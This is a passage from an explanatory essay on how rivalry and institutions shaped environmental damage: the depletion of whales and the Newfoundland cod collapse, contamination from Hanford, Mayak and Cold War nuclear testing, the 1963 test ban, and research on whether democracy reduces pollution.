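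The Soviet case therefore shows that a stock can be ruined without competing private firms. It is enough that the people in charge are rewarded for the catch and lose nothing when the animals disappear. Market fleets were also responsible, since other nations killed more than four-fifths of the whales taken in the twentieth century and had badly depleted the blue whale before the first Soviet factory ship reached the Antarctic in 1946.

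Rivalry also did little to protect the whales from cheating. Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, but the whaling nations, the Soviet Union above all, delayed them until 1972. Many delegates suspected Soviet cheating, and Norwegian whalers even guessed that Moscow supported strict limits because only its competitors would obey them. Nobody made a formal accusation, for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. When the observers came, the Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's. Some of the Japanese observers knew of illegal catches and kept quiet, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

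### Northern cod after the foreigners left

The cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland provide a more direct test of the effect of competition, because one government removed most of the rival fleets. From the 1950s, European and Soviet factory trawlers fished the stock, which lay largely outside Canadian jurisdiction. The catch reached 810,000 tons in 1968, about three times the highest yearly catch before the trawlers arrived. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast and excluded most foreign boats.

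Fish deaths from fishing dropped immediately, so rivalry between nations had been doing harm. But Canada then built up its own fleet to replace the foreign boats. In 1986 scientists concluded that the catch limit had to be halved, but the government left it unchanged. In 1992 it set a quota of about 188,000 tonnes, although boats had caught only about 129,000 the year before. A few months later it closed the fishery. The spawning stock had fallen by some 99 percent, and more than 35,000 people lost their jobs in the largest industrial closure in Canadian history.

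The stock estimates were too high for most of this period. The government's scientists relied partly on how much cod the trawlers caught per hour, and trawlers with sonar could find the last dense schools and fill their nets while the total shrank. Officials had adopted a cautious target, but because of this error boats took a much larger share of the fish than intended. Inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling, told the government that something was wrong, with little effect. Ministers also answered to voters whose jobs depended on the fish, many of whom pressed to keep the plants open. No body with the power to overrule a minister had the job of representing the cod.

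Some competition remained. Foreign boats still fished a corner of the Grand Banks beyond 200 miles, and inshore and offshore fishermen disputed their shares of the quota. But from the early 1980s each offshore company had its own allocation, which should have removed the reason to race. Some scientists also blame unusually cold water and the collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Ivashchenko and Clapham side with those who blame overfishing. The cold may better explain why the cod took so long to come back. Canada ended the moratorium only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2 percent of the 1968 catch.

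The Canadian government thus did most of what the model's sole owner avoids, although no equal rival was pressing it. The model assumes an owner who knows the size of the stock and wants the largest long-run profit, but the government did not know the size and had several goals, including employment before the next election.

### How diplomacy chose the target

For decades, fisheries managers on both sides of the Atlantic aimed for maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace every year. The historian Carmel Finley argues in *All the Fish in the Sea* (2011) that the idea became policy for diplomatic reasons before it had much scientific support.

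After 1945 American fishermen made demands that were hard to reconcile. Those in Alaska and on the West Coast wanted Japanese boats kept away from their salmon, while the Californian tuna fleet wanted to keep fishing close to Latin America, where Chile, Peru and Ecuador were claiming waters out to 200 miles. The navy wanted as few such claims as possible. Wilbert Chapman, a fisheries scientist with ties to the tuna industry, joined the State Department in 1948, and in 1949 the department announced maximum sustainable yield as the goal of American policy on the high seas. In 1954 Milner Schaefer published equations that gave the goal a firmer mathematical basis. The American delegation secured international backing for it at a conference in Rome in 1955.

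On Finley's account, the doctrine was useful because it let fleets take more until scientists could show that a stock was already yielding its maximum. Chile could not close its coast to American tuna boats without that proof. The Americans and Canadians could claim to have it for salmon, and Japan agreed in a 1952 treaty not to fish stocks that others were already using fully. Cold War governments also wanted large distant-water fleets as a presence at sea and a source of protein, so the burden of proof fell on the side with less political support.

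The whaling commission also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to limit catches, since doubt about the number of fin whales always counted in favour of another season. Biologists had discussed the largest sustainable catch well before the Cold War, so diplomacy can explain why states adopted the idea and in what form, but not where it came from. The idea also does not explain overfishing by itself. Canada's official target for cod after 1977 was stricter than maximum sustainable yield, and the cod still collapsed. The rule that fishing continues until somebody proves harm seems to have mattered more than a bad target.

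### Recoveries and new rules

Some whale populations have recovered since the hunting stopped. Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic had fallen to about 450 in the 1950s. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there were about 25,000, or some 93 percent of the number before whaling. Other populations have barely grown. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) puts the right whales of the eastern North Pacific at about 30, after Soviet crews killed hundreds from what may have been a slowly recovering population. A stock depleted by rival fleets can recover if the hunting stops, but it may not if only a few dozen animals are left.

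Fish have recovered where governments enforced limits. The United States rebuilt 50 stocks between 2000 and 2023 under a law that requires yearly catch limits and rebuilding deadlines. Ray Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that the stocks scientists regularly assess, which supply about half of the world's catch, had been growing on average and were above the level that gives the maximum yield. Hilborn disputed Clark's fears about private owners, but the finding rests on a large database and fits the regional pattern in other surveys.

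Rival states have successfully managed a shared fishery in at least one hard case. For years the countries fishing Atlantic bluefin tuna set quotas above scientific advice and then exceeded them. "If I know there are no police, I'm going to speed," said Roger Del Ponte, a French captain whom Ivashchenko and Clapham quote. Around 2010, when Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in the fish, the same countries cut the quota sharply, put observers on boats, and required documents for each shipment. The eastern stock rebounded, and the quota has since risen well above its earlier level. These states shared a commercial interest in tuna, as whalers did in whales, but tuna breed much faster. Unlike in whaling, inspectors could also check the catch, and outsiders could credibly threaten to shut the market.

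In its 2025 review, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) judged that fishing had pushed 35.5 percent of 2,570 stocks below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, compared with about 10 percent in 1974. The sustainable stocks are larger and supply 77 percent of landings. The condition of stocks depends closely on how they are managed. About 93 percent are in good condition in the Northeast Pacific, but only about 35 percent are in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where many states share the fish. Rival states manage tuna through regional commissions, and 87 percent of tuna stocks are in good condition, compared with 29 percent of stocks of deep-sea species, which breed slowly and are poorly monitored.

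Governments paid an estimated 35 billion dollars in fishing subsidies in 2018, and more than half of it increased the fleets' capacity to fish. By lowering costs, such subsidies let fleets keep fishing a stock after it has become too small to fish profitably without them. In June 2022, members of the World Trade Organization agreed to stop subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without a plan to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies took effect on 15 September 2025 and binds only members that have accepted it. India, which has one of the largest fishing populations, had not accepted it by then. The agreement does not cover general support for fuel and new boats, which makes up most of the harmful subsidies. If members do not adopt rules for that support within four years of the agreement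 taking effect, the agreement will lapse unless they decide to keep it.

The High Seas Treaty came into force on 17 January 2026, after more than 60 states had ratified it. It covers the waters beyond national jurisdiction, nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Its members must hold their first conference within a year, and can then create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. They must not undermine existing fisheries bodies, so regional commissions will keep control of quotas on the high seas. A member that opposes a protected area may still opt out of it, as whaling nations opted out of catch limits. Unlike those nations, it must base its objection on one of the few grounds listed in the treaty, adopt measures of equivalent effect where it can, and renew the objection every three years.

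## What did the Cold War arms race do to land, water and the people living near it?

The nuclear arms race damaged rivers and farmland and harmed people, though neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had set out to do so. In whaling, by contrast, the fleets damaged the whale populations they were competing for.

The United States and the Soviet Union made the plutonium for their first bombs at two plants beside rivers. The United States built Hanford on the Columbia River, in Washington State, during the Second World War. The Soviet Union began building Mayak in the southern Urals in May 1946, beside the Techa, a small, slow river. Workers at these plants irradiated uranium in a reactor, dissolved it in acid and extracted a little plutonium. Almost everything else was radioactive waste, and both plants released much of it into the river, the air and the ground.

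Historian Kate Brown, who wrote a comparative history of the two plants, calls them "disasters by design" because most of the contamination came from routine work, not accidents. In Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview about the book, she estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies, nearly four times her figure for the 1986 Chernobyl accident. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) Her book gives a lower figure of at least 200 million, according to Physics World.

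The total radioactivity released is a poor guide to harm. Hanford's reactors discharged cooling water containing about 110 million curies into the Columbia, a large, fast river, according to the conservation group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), but most of that came from substances that decay quickly. Mayak released 2.75 million curies into the Techa River, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. That was one-fortieth as much, but it included strontium-90 and caesium-137, which take about thirty years to lose half their radioactivity, and villagers drank the water.

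### The villages on the Techa

Mayak produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949. When the plant ran short of storage tanks, it discharged its waste into a nearby river, about 98 percent of it between December 1949 and November 1951 (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009, *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*). In 1950 some 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream, and at first nobody told them about the waste.

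The authorities began to restrict use of the water in 1951, and between 1953 and 1961 they moved 7,500 people away from the upper river. By then the villagers had already received most of their dose, which averaged between 35 and 1,700 millisieverts depending on the village. Natural sources give most people two or three millisieverts a year. Other villages stayed, including Muslyumovo, where in 2004 the river still held six times the strontium level at which Russian rules call for action.

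Mayak also contaminated the land around it. In September 1957 a waste tank exploded and released some 20 million curies. About a tenth of that drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived, and the authorities evacuated some 10,200 of them. The plant had been dumping waste into Lake Karachay as well, and in the spring of 1967 wind blew contaminated dust from the lake's dried bed over a district of 41,500 people.

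The best evidence on deaths is for the Techa. *Solid cancer mortality in the techa river cohort (1950-2007)* (2013) traced 29,730 people who had lived along the river in the 1950s. By 2007, 2,303 of them had died of solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia. The paper attributed about 50 of those deaths, or 2 percent, to the radiation, though the data are compatible with anything from almost none to twice as many. *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* (2015) found that new cases of cancer also rose with dose, even after allowing for smoking.

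Brown gives a much darker picture. She says that 97 percent of people in the river communities have some chronic health problem, but she gives no comparison group, and chronic illness is common everywhere. Her figure is compatible with the 50 deaths, since a person can be ill without dying of cancer. Soviet doctors diagnosed some villagers with chronic radiation syndrome, which causes fatigue, aches and anaemia, according to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by Brown. The 50 deaths do not include these cases.

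### Iodine from Hanford

Hanford's most dangerous release was iodine-131, which fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so nearly all of it decays if a plant waits before processing spent fuel. After the recommended 90 days in a pond, about one part in 2,400 of the iodine remains. After 30 days, about one part in 13 remains, so processing the fuel then can release some 180 times as much.

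During the war, Hanford processed "green" fuel, which had been left to cool for only a short time, because its managers feared a German bomb and then hurried to make one for use on Japan. Between 1944 and 1957 the plant released about 725,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with 15 to 24 curies in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Mayak processed green fuel for many years.

In December 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test, the US Air Force had Hanford process green fuel with the filters off, then tracked the released iodine across eastern Washington. The likely purpose was to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. Nobody warned the people downwind, who learned of this "Green Run" after Hanford released early records in 1986. The reporter who broke the story wrote *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* in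 The Spokesman-Review.

The official Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined 3,440 people exposed as children, whose thyroids had received an estimated average of 174 milligrays. (A gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue.) Those with higher doses had no more thyroid disease than those with lower doses. The *HTDS Guide* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adds that this does not prove the iodine harmless, but that any effect is probably too small for such a study to detect. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* reports citizens' groups' objection that the researchers had exaggerated the study's power to find harm. The objection has some merit, because only 19 people in the study had thyroid cancer and the researchers had to reconstruct doses from people's memories of what they drank as infants. Still, the result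 makes a large epidemic of thyroid disease around Hanford unlikely.

### What managers knew and whom they protected

Managers on both sides understood early that plutonium was highly toxic. Brown found that Soviet officials described their plutonium plant as a battlefront where some people would die. In 1962, staff at the American plant at Hanford considered building an artificial lake to hold contaminated water, but concluded that it would cost more than releasing the water into the Columbia River.

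Hanford in America and Mayak in the Urals depended on skilled, reliable workers. Each plant housed them and their families in a closed town, Richland for Hanford and Ozersk for Mayak, with good pay, schools and health care. When a permanent worker's badge showed too high a dose, managers moved that person to cleaner work and gave the contaminated job to temporary workers. At Mayak these were soldiers and prisoners, and at Hanford they were soldiers and migrant labourers, many from minorities. Nobody monitored the temporary workers, who left with any radioactive material they had breathed in or swallowed still in their bodies.

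Dependence therefore gave residents of the closed towns some protection that their neighbours lacked, though this protection was weaker in the Soviet Union. According to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, Mayak's permanent workers received larger average external doses than the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and far larger ones than Hanford workers. Brown stresses that both plants mostly harmed ethnic minorities and the poor outside the fence. On the Techa, though, Tatars and Bashkirs made up 24 percent of the exposed population, and most of the rest were Russians.

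### Fallout from the tests

Testing nuclear bombs released far more radioactive iodine than making them did. The release figures below come from *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*, and the health findings come from the CDC.

| Source | Iodine-131, million curies | Thyroid findings |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands tests, 1946–58 | 6,300 | More nodules and underactive thyroids, mainly after exposure in childhood |
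| Nevada tests, 1952–70 | 150 | More nodules, some indication of more cancer |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | 50 | Large increase in cancer among children |
| Hanford, 1944–72 | 0.74 | No increase linked to dose |

The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, while it controlled the islands, and the explosions equalled more than 7,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to *Interpretive policy analysis*. The worst exposure to fallout followed the Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1 March 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. In the 1990s Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues screened 3,709 islanders born before Bravo and found 30 thyroid cancers (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007). How many of these the fallout caused is uncertain, since screening also finds slow-growing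 cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

In Nevada the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American weapons programme, preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, which sent the fallout over thinly populated Utah. But radioactive iodine from the tests reached people across the country in milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that Americans alive at the time of the tests had received an average thyroid dose of about 20 milligrays, and that the exposure might cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers over their lifetimes.

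The Soviet Union set off 473 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk, its main test site, in Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. In *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*, Drozdovitch, Lipikhina and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the doses of 3,183 people, most of whom had been children or teenagers living near the site. The average dose was 430 milligrays, about two and a half times the Hanford average, and the highest was 13,700 milligrays. The exposure came mostly from the milk of cows and mares. Soviet teams had measured fallout in only 35 of the 146 settlements where these people lived, so the researchers had to estimate it for the others.

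Dyussupov, Kissina and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, found that between 1965 and 1974 villagers near the site died of cancer at six times the rate of people in a district with little fallout. That ratio is probably too high, because the two populations differed in age and ethnic make-up. The study also relied on a register of deaths and calculated doses. When the researchers allowed for age, sex and year of birth, the predicted chance that a death was due to cancer rose from about 17 percent at almost no dose to 25 percent at 1,000 millisieverts, a much smaller but still serious difference.

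### Cleanup and compensation

The Energy Department estimates that finishing the cleanup of its nuclear sites will cost more than half a trillion dollars, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. The department has finished work at 92 of 107 sites, but Hanford is among the 15 that remain. The estimate includes cleanup from government energy research as well as weapons. The cost also depends on the cleanup method, and GAO estimates that turning more of Hanford's less radioactive waste into a cement-like grout could save up to 210 billion dollars.

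Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, let it lapse in 2024, and revived and expanded it in July 2025. It pays $25,000 to $100,000 to people with certain illnesses who lived downwind of American atmospheric tests, took part in those tests, worked with uranium, or lived near some sites contaminated with waste from the wartime bomb project. On 17 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards under the revived law had passed $1 billion and that it had approved over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims. Nearly 50,000 claims had been pending a month earlier, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026).

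The law covers fallout from tests within the United States, so it leaves out the Marshall Islanders. They received a separate fund of 150 million dollars in 1986, and a tribunal later awarded them over two billion dollars, most of which remains unpaid. The law's definition of a downwinder also excludes people who breathed iodine from Hanford, many of whom spent years suing the companies that had run the plant. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that Guam's delegate to Congress introduced a bill in August 2026 to expand the law again.

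### Was the arms race the cause?

Brown argues that the two plants "orbited each other". Whenever one risked a budget cut, an achievement at the other revived the first one's funding, and constant pressure to produce more led managers to take dangerous short cuts. The timing of Mayak's dumping into the Techa fits this argument, since it was heaviest in the two years after the first Soviet test, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a few. The Green Run fits even better, because without a rival the United States would have had no reason to practice detection.

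Other evidence fits less well. According to a federal reconstruction, Hanford released about three-quarters of its iodine in 1945 alone, before the Cold War began. Iodine emissions then fell sharply while plutonium output climbed, because the plant cooled its fuel for longer and installed filters. The arms race did not force Hanford to keep polluting the air once there was a cheap way to avoid it. River discharges did grow with output, but the 1962 calculation suggests that managers allowed them partly to save money.

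Civilian industry in the same period often behaved just as badly. General Electric, which ran Hanford for the government from 1946 until the mid-1960s, also made electrical equipment at two factories on the Hudson River in New York State. Between about 1947 and 1977, those factories discharged up to 1.3 million pounds of PCBs, toxic oils that build up in fish. In Japan, the chemical company Chisso released mercury into Minamata Bay until 1968, although its own doctor's experiment on cats had implicated the factory in 1959. Japan has officially recognized more than 2,000 people as victims. Neither company was in an arms race, but both had market competitors, so a different kind of rivalry may have contributed.

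The Aral Sea is a better test, because one state controlled it. In 1960 this salt lake in Central Asia was the world's fourth largest lake, at about 68,000 square kilometres. Soviet planners took more and more water from its two rivers, mainly for cotton, and the irrigated area in the basin grew from about 4.5 million hectares to more than 7 million by 1990. In some years of the 1980s almost no river water reached the sea. By then the fishing industry, which had landed some 40,000 tonnes a year, had collapsed. The lake later shrank to about a tenth of its old area, and wind now carries salt and farm chemicals from the dry bed over nearby towns.

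Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink and judged the cotton to be worth more. They wanted export earnings and independence from foreign suppliers. Cotton fibre is also used to make explosives, so rivalry with the West may have raised the targets. But the case is closer to Soviet whaling, where officials answered for output and not for what they used up. Governments have also drained lakes and rivers for ordinary reasons. Los Angeles, for example, emptied Owens Lake in the 1920s for its water supply. The Aral did not refill after the Cold War, as the five new states that inherited the basin kept most of the irrigation. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam that holds water in the small northern part of the sea, which lies entirely within its borders. Fish returned there, while the larger southern part continued to dry.

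Secrecy seems to best explain why the damage around the plutonium plants went on for so long. When a military reactor caught fire at Windscale, England, in October 1957, the authorities stopped local milk sales within days, although the government kept its full inquiry report secret for thirty years. At Hanford, nobody could demand a similar ban because the neighbours knew nothing of the releases. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* explains that the army's fallout measurements there stayed secret until 2013, and that researchers had relied until then on summaries France sent to the UN. The US federal government signed a binding cleanup agreement for Hanford with Washington State in May 1989, a little over three years after the site's records came out and before the Cold War ended.

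Courts and newspapers did little while the weapons programme had priority, and American courts seldom acted against the government when it pleaded national security. Utah ranchers whose sheep died after tests in 1953 sued and lost, and in 1982 the same judge found that the government had deceived the court. Two years later another judge ruled for ten cancer victims and their families, but an appeals court held in 1987 that the government was immune. Courts could eventually act against a private polluter. New York State brought a case against General Electric in 1975 over pollution of the Hudson, and the company later paid over a billion dollars to dredge the river.

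No one can separate these causes completely, because the rivalry was the main reason for the secrecy. But both superpowers were in the rivalry and both kept secrets, and Mayak did far more harm than its American counterparts. The difference probably came from a poorer country's haste to catch up and a government that its own citizens could not sue, question or vote out. Hostility has also affected what people can learn about the damage. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how Russian and Western scientists jointly studied Mayak's workers and neighbours for almost thirty years, until the United States ended its funding after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

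### The Partial Test Ban

On 5 August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Despite the bitter rivalry, they reached an agreement that also protected outsiders.

Pressure for a ban on nuclear testing began with the 1954 Bravo test, whose fallout hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the men died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks of Bravo, and a petition in Japan gathered about thirty million signatures. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by thousands of scientists.

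Fallout also gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object to testing. The strontium-90 in fallout behaves much like calcium, so it passes from grass into milk and from milk into growing bones and teeth. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting children's milk teeth in December 1958 and gathered about 300,000. The physician Louise Reiss reported in 1961 that strontium-90 had risen steadily in the teeth of children born during the 1950s. That November, thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against testing, and "pure milk" was one of their themes. When President Kennedy presented the test ban treaty on television, he said the harm to children was "not a statistical issue", even though the number affected might seem small.

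The people at risk now included the families of voters and officials in the countries doing the testing, an advantage the villagers along the Techa had never had. It is hard to say how much the protests influenced the leaders, since the American and Soviet governments also wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis and wanted to make it harder for other countries to build bombs. Soviet citizens had no comparable movement, although some Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had urged an end to atmospheric tests.

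The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests because they disagreed about inspections. Aircraft and ground stations could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three and suspected the Americans of wanting to spy. The weapons laboratories and the military also wanted to keep testing, and the American chiefs of staff supported the partial ban on condition that underground tests continued. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

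The 1963 treaty allows a state to test underground if the radioactive debris stays within its own borders. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and 354 of the explosions at Semipalatinsk were underground. Strontium levels in milk fell within a few years, so the treaty protected the people who had pressed for it, but the arms race continued largely unhindered. The bargain was easier to reach because neither side had to give up a weapon it wanted.

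France did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It carried out 41 atmospheric tests in Polynesia from 1966, according to *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls*, despite protests from neighbouring countries. It moved its tests underground after 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

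Underground nuclear tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas, as one did at Semipalatinsk in February 1989. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call for protests. Censorship had loosened by then, and the movement he started soon collected over a million signatures. The Soviet Union conducted its last test at Semipalatinsk that October, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991.

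## Do political rights protect the environment, and who is left without a vote?

Soviet citizens could do little about contamination around their country's weapons sites until censorship loosened. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have asked whether political rights protect the environment in general, mostly by comparing pollution in more and less democratic countries.

### Why elected leaders might clean up

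In the usual argument, a leader needs the support of a certain group of people to stay in office. The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues call this group the winning coalition. A leader can reward a small coalition with money and privileges, but has to win over a large one with public goods such as clean air, which everybody enjoys at once.

Suppose a government has 100 million dollars. It can build sewage works worth 20 dollars to each of the country's 10 million inhabitants, or it can give the money to the people who keep it in power. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 officers and officials can pay each of them 100,000 dollars, which is worth far more to them than the sewage works. An elected leader who needs six million voters could pay each of them only about 17 dollars, so the sewage works would please them more. In this invented example, the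 sewage works become the better choice once a leader needs more than five million supporters.

Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, add that members of a ruling elite can move to a cleaner district, and that they pay a larger share of the cost of a cleanup than an ordinary voter would. Citizens with a free press also learn about air pollution sooner.

Other features of democracy work against the environment. A dozen steel companies can organise a lobby more easily than the millions of people who breathe their smoke, a point the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Many voters want cheap petrol, and a politician who faces an election within four years gains little from a cleanup whose benefits take twenty years to appear. Voters can see that parliament has passed a law but not whether anyone enforces it, so leaders have a reason to promise more than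 they deliver.

### What the comparisons found

*Freedom, Growth, and the Environment* (Barrett and Graddy, 1998; journal version 2000) combined United Nations measurements of three air pollutants in cities and eleven indicators of river water quality with scores for political and civil freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation. At the same income, freer countries had less sulphur dioxide, smoke and heavy dust in the air, and fewer faecal bacteria in their rivers. The effect on sulphur dioxide was large enough that a middle-income country with few freedoms could reduce this pollutant at least as much by granting more freedom as by growing richer.

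Freedom made no difference to nitrates or to the oxygen content of rivers. This puzzled Barrett and Graddy, because sewage treatment that removes bacteria should also raise the oxygen level. But they noticed that the pollutants freedom did affect were mostly the ones that make people ill.

In *Effects of political institutions on air quality*, Bernauer and Koubi (2009) studied sulphur dioxide in 107 cities in 42 countries between 1971 and 1996. They too found cleaner air in more democratic countries. Presidential democracies had cleaner air than parliamentary ones. Air was also cleaner where green parties were strong and dirtier where labour unions were strong, perhaps because unions defend jobs in polluting plants. These results are only partly independent of Barrett and Graddy's, since both studies used measurements from the same United Nations network.

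The findings are less consistent for other kinds of damage. Midlarsky (1998), in *Democracy and the Environment*, found that democracies did worse on deforestation, soil erosion by water and carbon dioxide. Quan Li and Rafael Reuveny (2006) studied five kinds of damage and reached a more favourable conclusion about democracy. Their carbon dioxide results, which covered 143 countries from 1961 to 1997, depended on how they measured democracy. On a graded scale, more democratic countries emitted less per person. When they sorted countries into democracies and others, the difference disappeared, although countries they classed as autocracies did emit more.

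Bättig and Bernauer asked whether democracies do more about climate change, and they measured promises separately from results. They built an index of commitment from 0 to 1 for 185 countries. A country scored higher if it quickly ratified the 1992 climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, filed its reports on time and paid its dues. They then looked at emissions between 1990 and 2004. The countries below come from their data.

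| Country | Commitment | Average yearly change in greenhouse gases per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |
| Iran | 0.45 | +3.9% |

China scored slightly higher than the United States because it ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the United States did not. North Korea's emissions fell because its economy collapsed.

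Across all the countries, after allowing for income, moving from China's level of political rights to Canada's raised commitment by 19 percent and improved the level of emissions by 6 percent, but did not significantly affect how fast emissions grew. Democracies did worse on a measure of emissions relative to income, though Bättig and Bernauer doubted that model because oil, gas and coal production dominated it. Rich democracies had the widest gap between what they promised and what they did. This was partly because transport emissions grew faster in democracies. Bättig and Bernauer suspected that elected governments find it hard to restrict driving.

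Since 2004 some democracies have cut emissions substantially. Britain's are now less than half their 1990 level, partly because it closed its coal power stations. But the United States left the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2026.

Eric Neumayer's *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (2002) found that democracies sign and ratify more environmental agreements and protect a larger share of their land. Marina Povitkina's *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* found that democracy is associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption is low, and that corrupt democracies do no better than authoritarian states.

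In the most recent review, *Democracy and the Environment* (2026), Baragwanath and Gulzar find at best a weak positive link between the two, confirm it with new data, and argue that "democracy" is too coarse a category to explain much. Jana von Stein, in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, measured free elections, civil liberties and constraints on the government separately. Freer elections were associated with more sulphur dioxide and greenhouse gases, which suggests that the benefit came from the other parts. But elections and liberties usually occur together. In Barrett and Graddy's data, the correlation between political and civil freedom was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that they always moved together, so it is hard to tell statistically which of them reduces air pollution.

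In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) found no evidence so far that recent setbacks for democracy have weakened climate policy, although liberal democracies still tend to do better than autocracies. If democracy had a strong and quick effect on climate policy, its decline should have left some trace by now. The effect may be slow, however, because laws and power stations outlast the governments that created them.

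### Income and reverse causation

Most rich countries are democracies, so it is easy to mistake the effects of income for those of democracy. In Barrett and Graddy's three sets of air data, the correlation between freedom and income was between 0.72 and 0.84. Many economists also expect pollution to rise as a poor country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to care, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. All the main studies control for income, but they have few poor democracies and few rich autocracies to compare.

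Rich countries can also import what they used to make. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), the environmental advantage of democracies over autocracies disappears when researchers count the pollution from goods that democracies buy abroad. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel becomes cleaner by the usual measures, but the people living beside the foreign steelworks have no vote in the importing country.

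Comparing each country with itself over time is one way to separate the effect of democracy from that of the country's other features. When Barrett and Graddy did this, the effect of freedom on pollution held for sulphur dioxide, heavy dust and faecal bacteria but weakened for smoke. In *Political Institutions, Energy Transitions, and Air Quality*, Martinez-Alvarez found that democratization was associated with fewer deaths from air pollution across 12,990 metropolitan areas. For climate emissions, however, the cross-country study *Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* found that democracies emit less than other states, but that countries which become democratic do not cut emissions in the same way.

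Laura Policardo's *Is Democracy Good for the Environment?* followed 47 countries through changes of regime, and its results are more favourable to democracy. But many of the best-known transitions took place in Eastern Europe after 1989, when heavy industry was collapsing and emissions would have fallen under almost any government.

Pollution may also affect democracy. Rossello, Reatini and colleagues (2026), in *Airless democracy*, matched daily pollution to the results of 32 Italian elections between 2013 and 2022 and found that fewer people vote when the air is dirtier than usual. They checked this using wind speed, which changes the air but should have little other effect on politics. If dirty air weakens participation elsewhere, part of the link between democracy and clean air comes from clean air helping democracy. The effect is probably too small to explain differences between countries.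 Pollution can also help bring democracy about. In the 1980s, protests over a Danube dam in Hungary and dirty air in Bulgaria became protests against Communist rule. Because these new democracies inherited the pollution, they would make democracy look dirtier than it is.

The measurements are also biased. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014) examined reports to Europe's water monitoring network from 1965 to 2005. Richer and more democratic countries reported more, and countries monitored less in river basins under heavier environmental pressure. If the dirtiest rivers in undemocratic countries are missing from the data, the studies understate the benefit of political rights.

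The evidence suggests that democracy modestly reduces local pollution that makes people ill, but reduces greenhouse gases much less. Kinda studied 122 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that democracy directly reduced sulphur dioxide more than carbon dioxide. Both reductions were partly offset because democracies attracted more investment, which increased pollution. *Pollution, Economic Development and Democracy* (2012) found the same difference between local and global pollution in the Middle East and North Africa.

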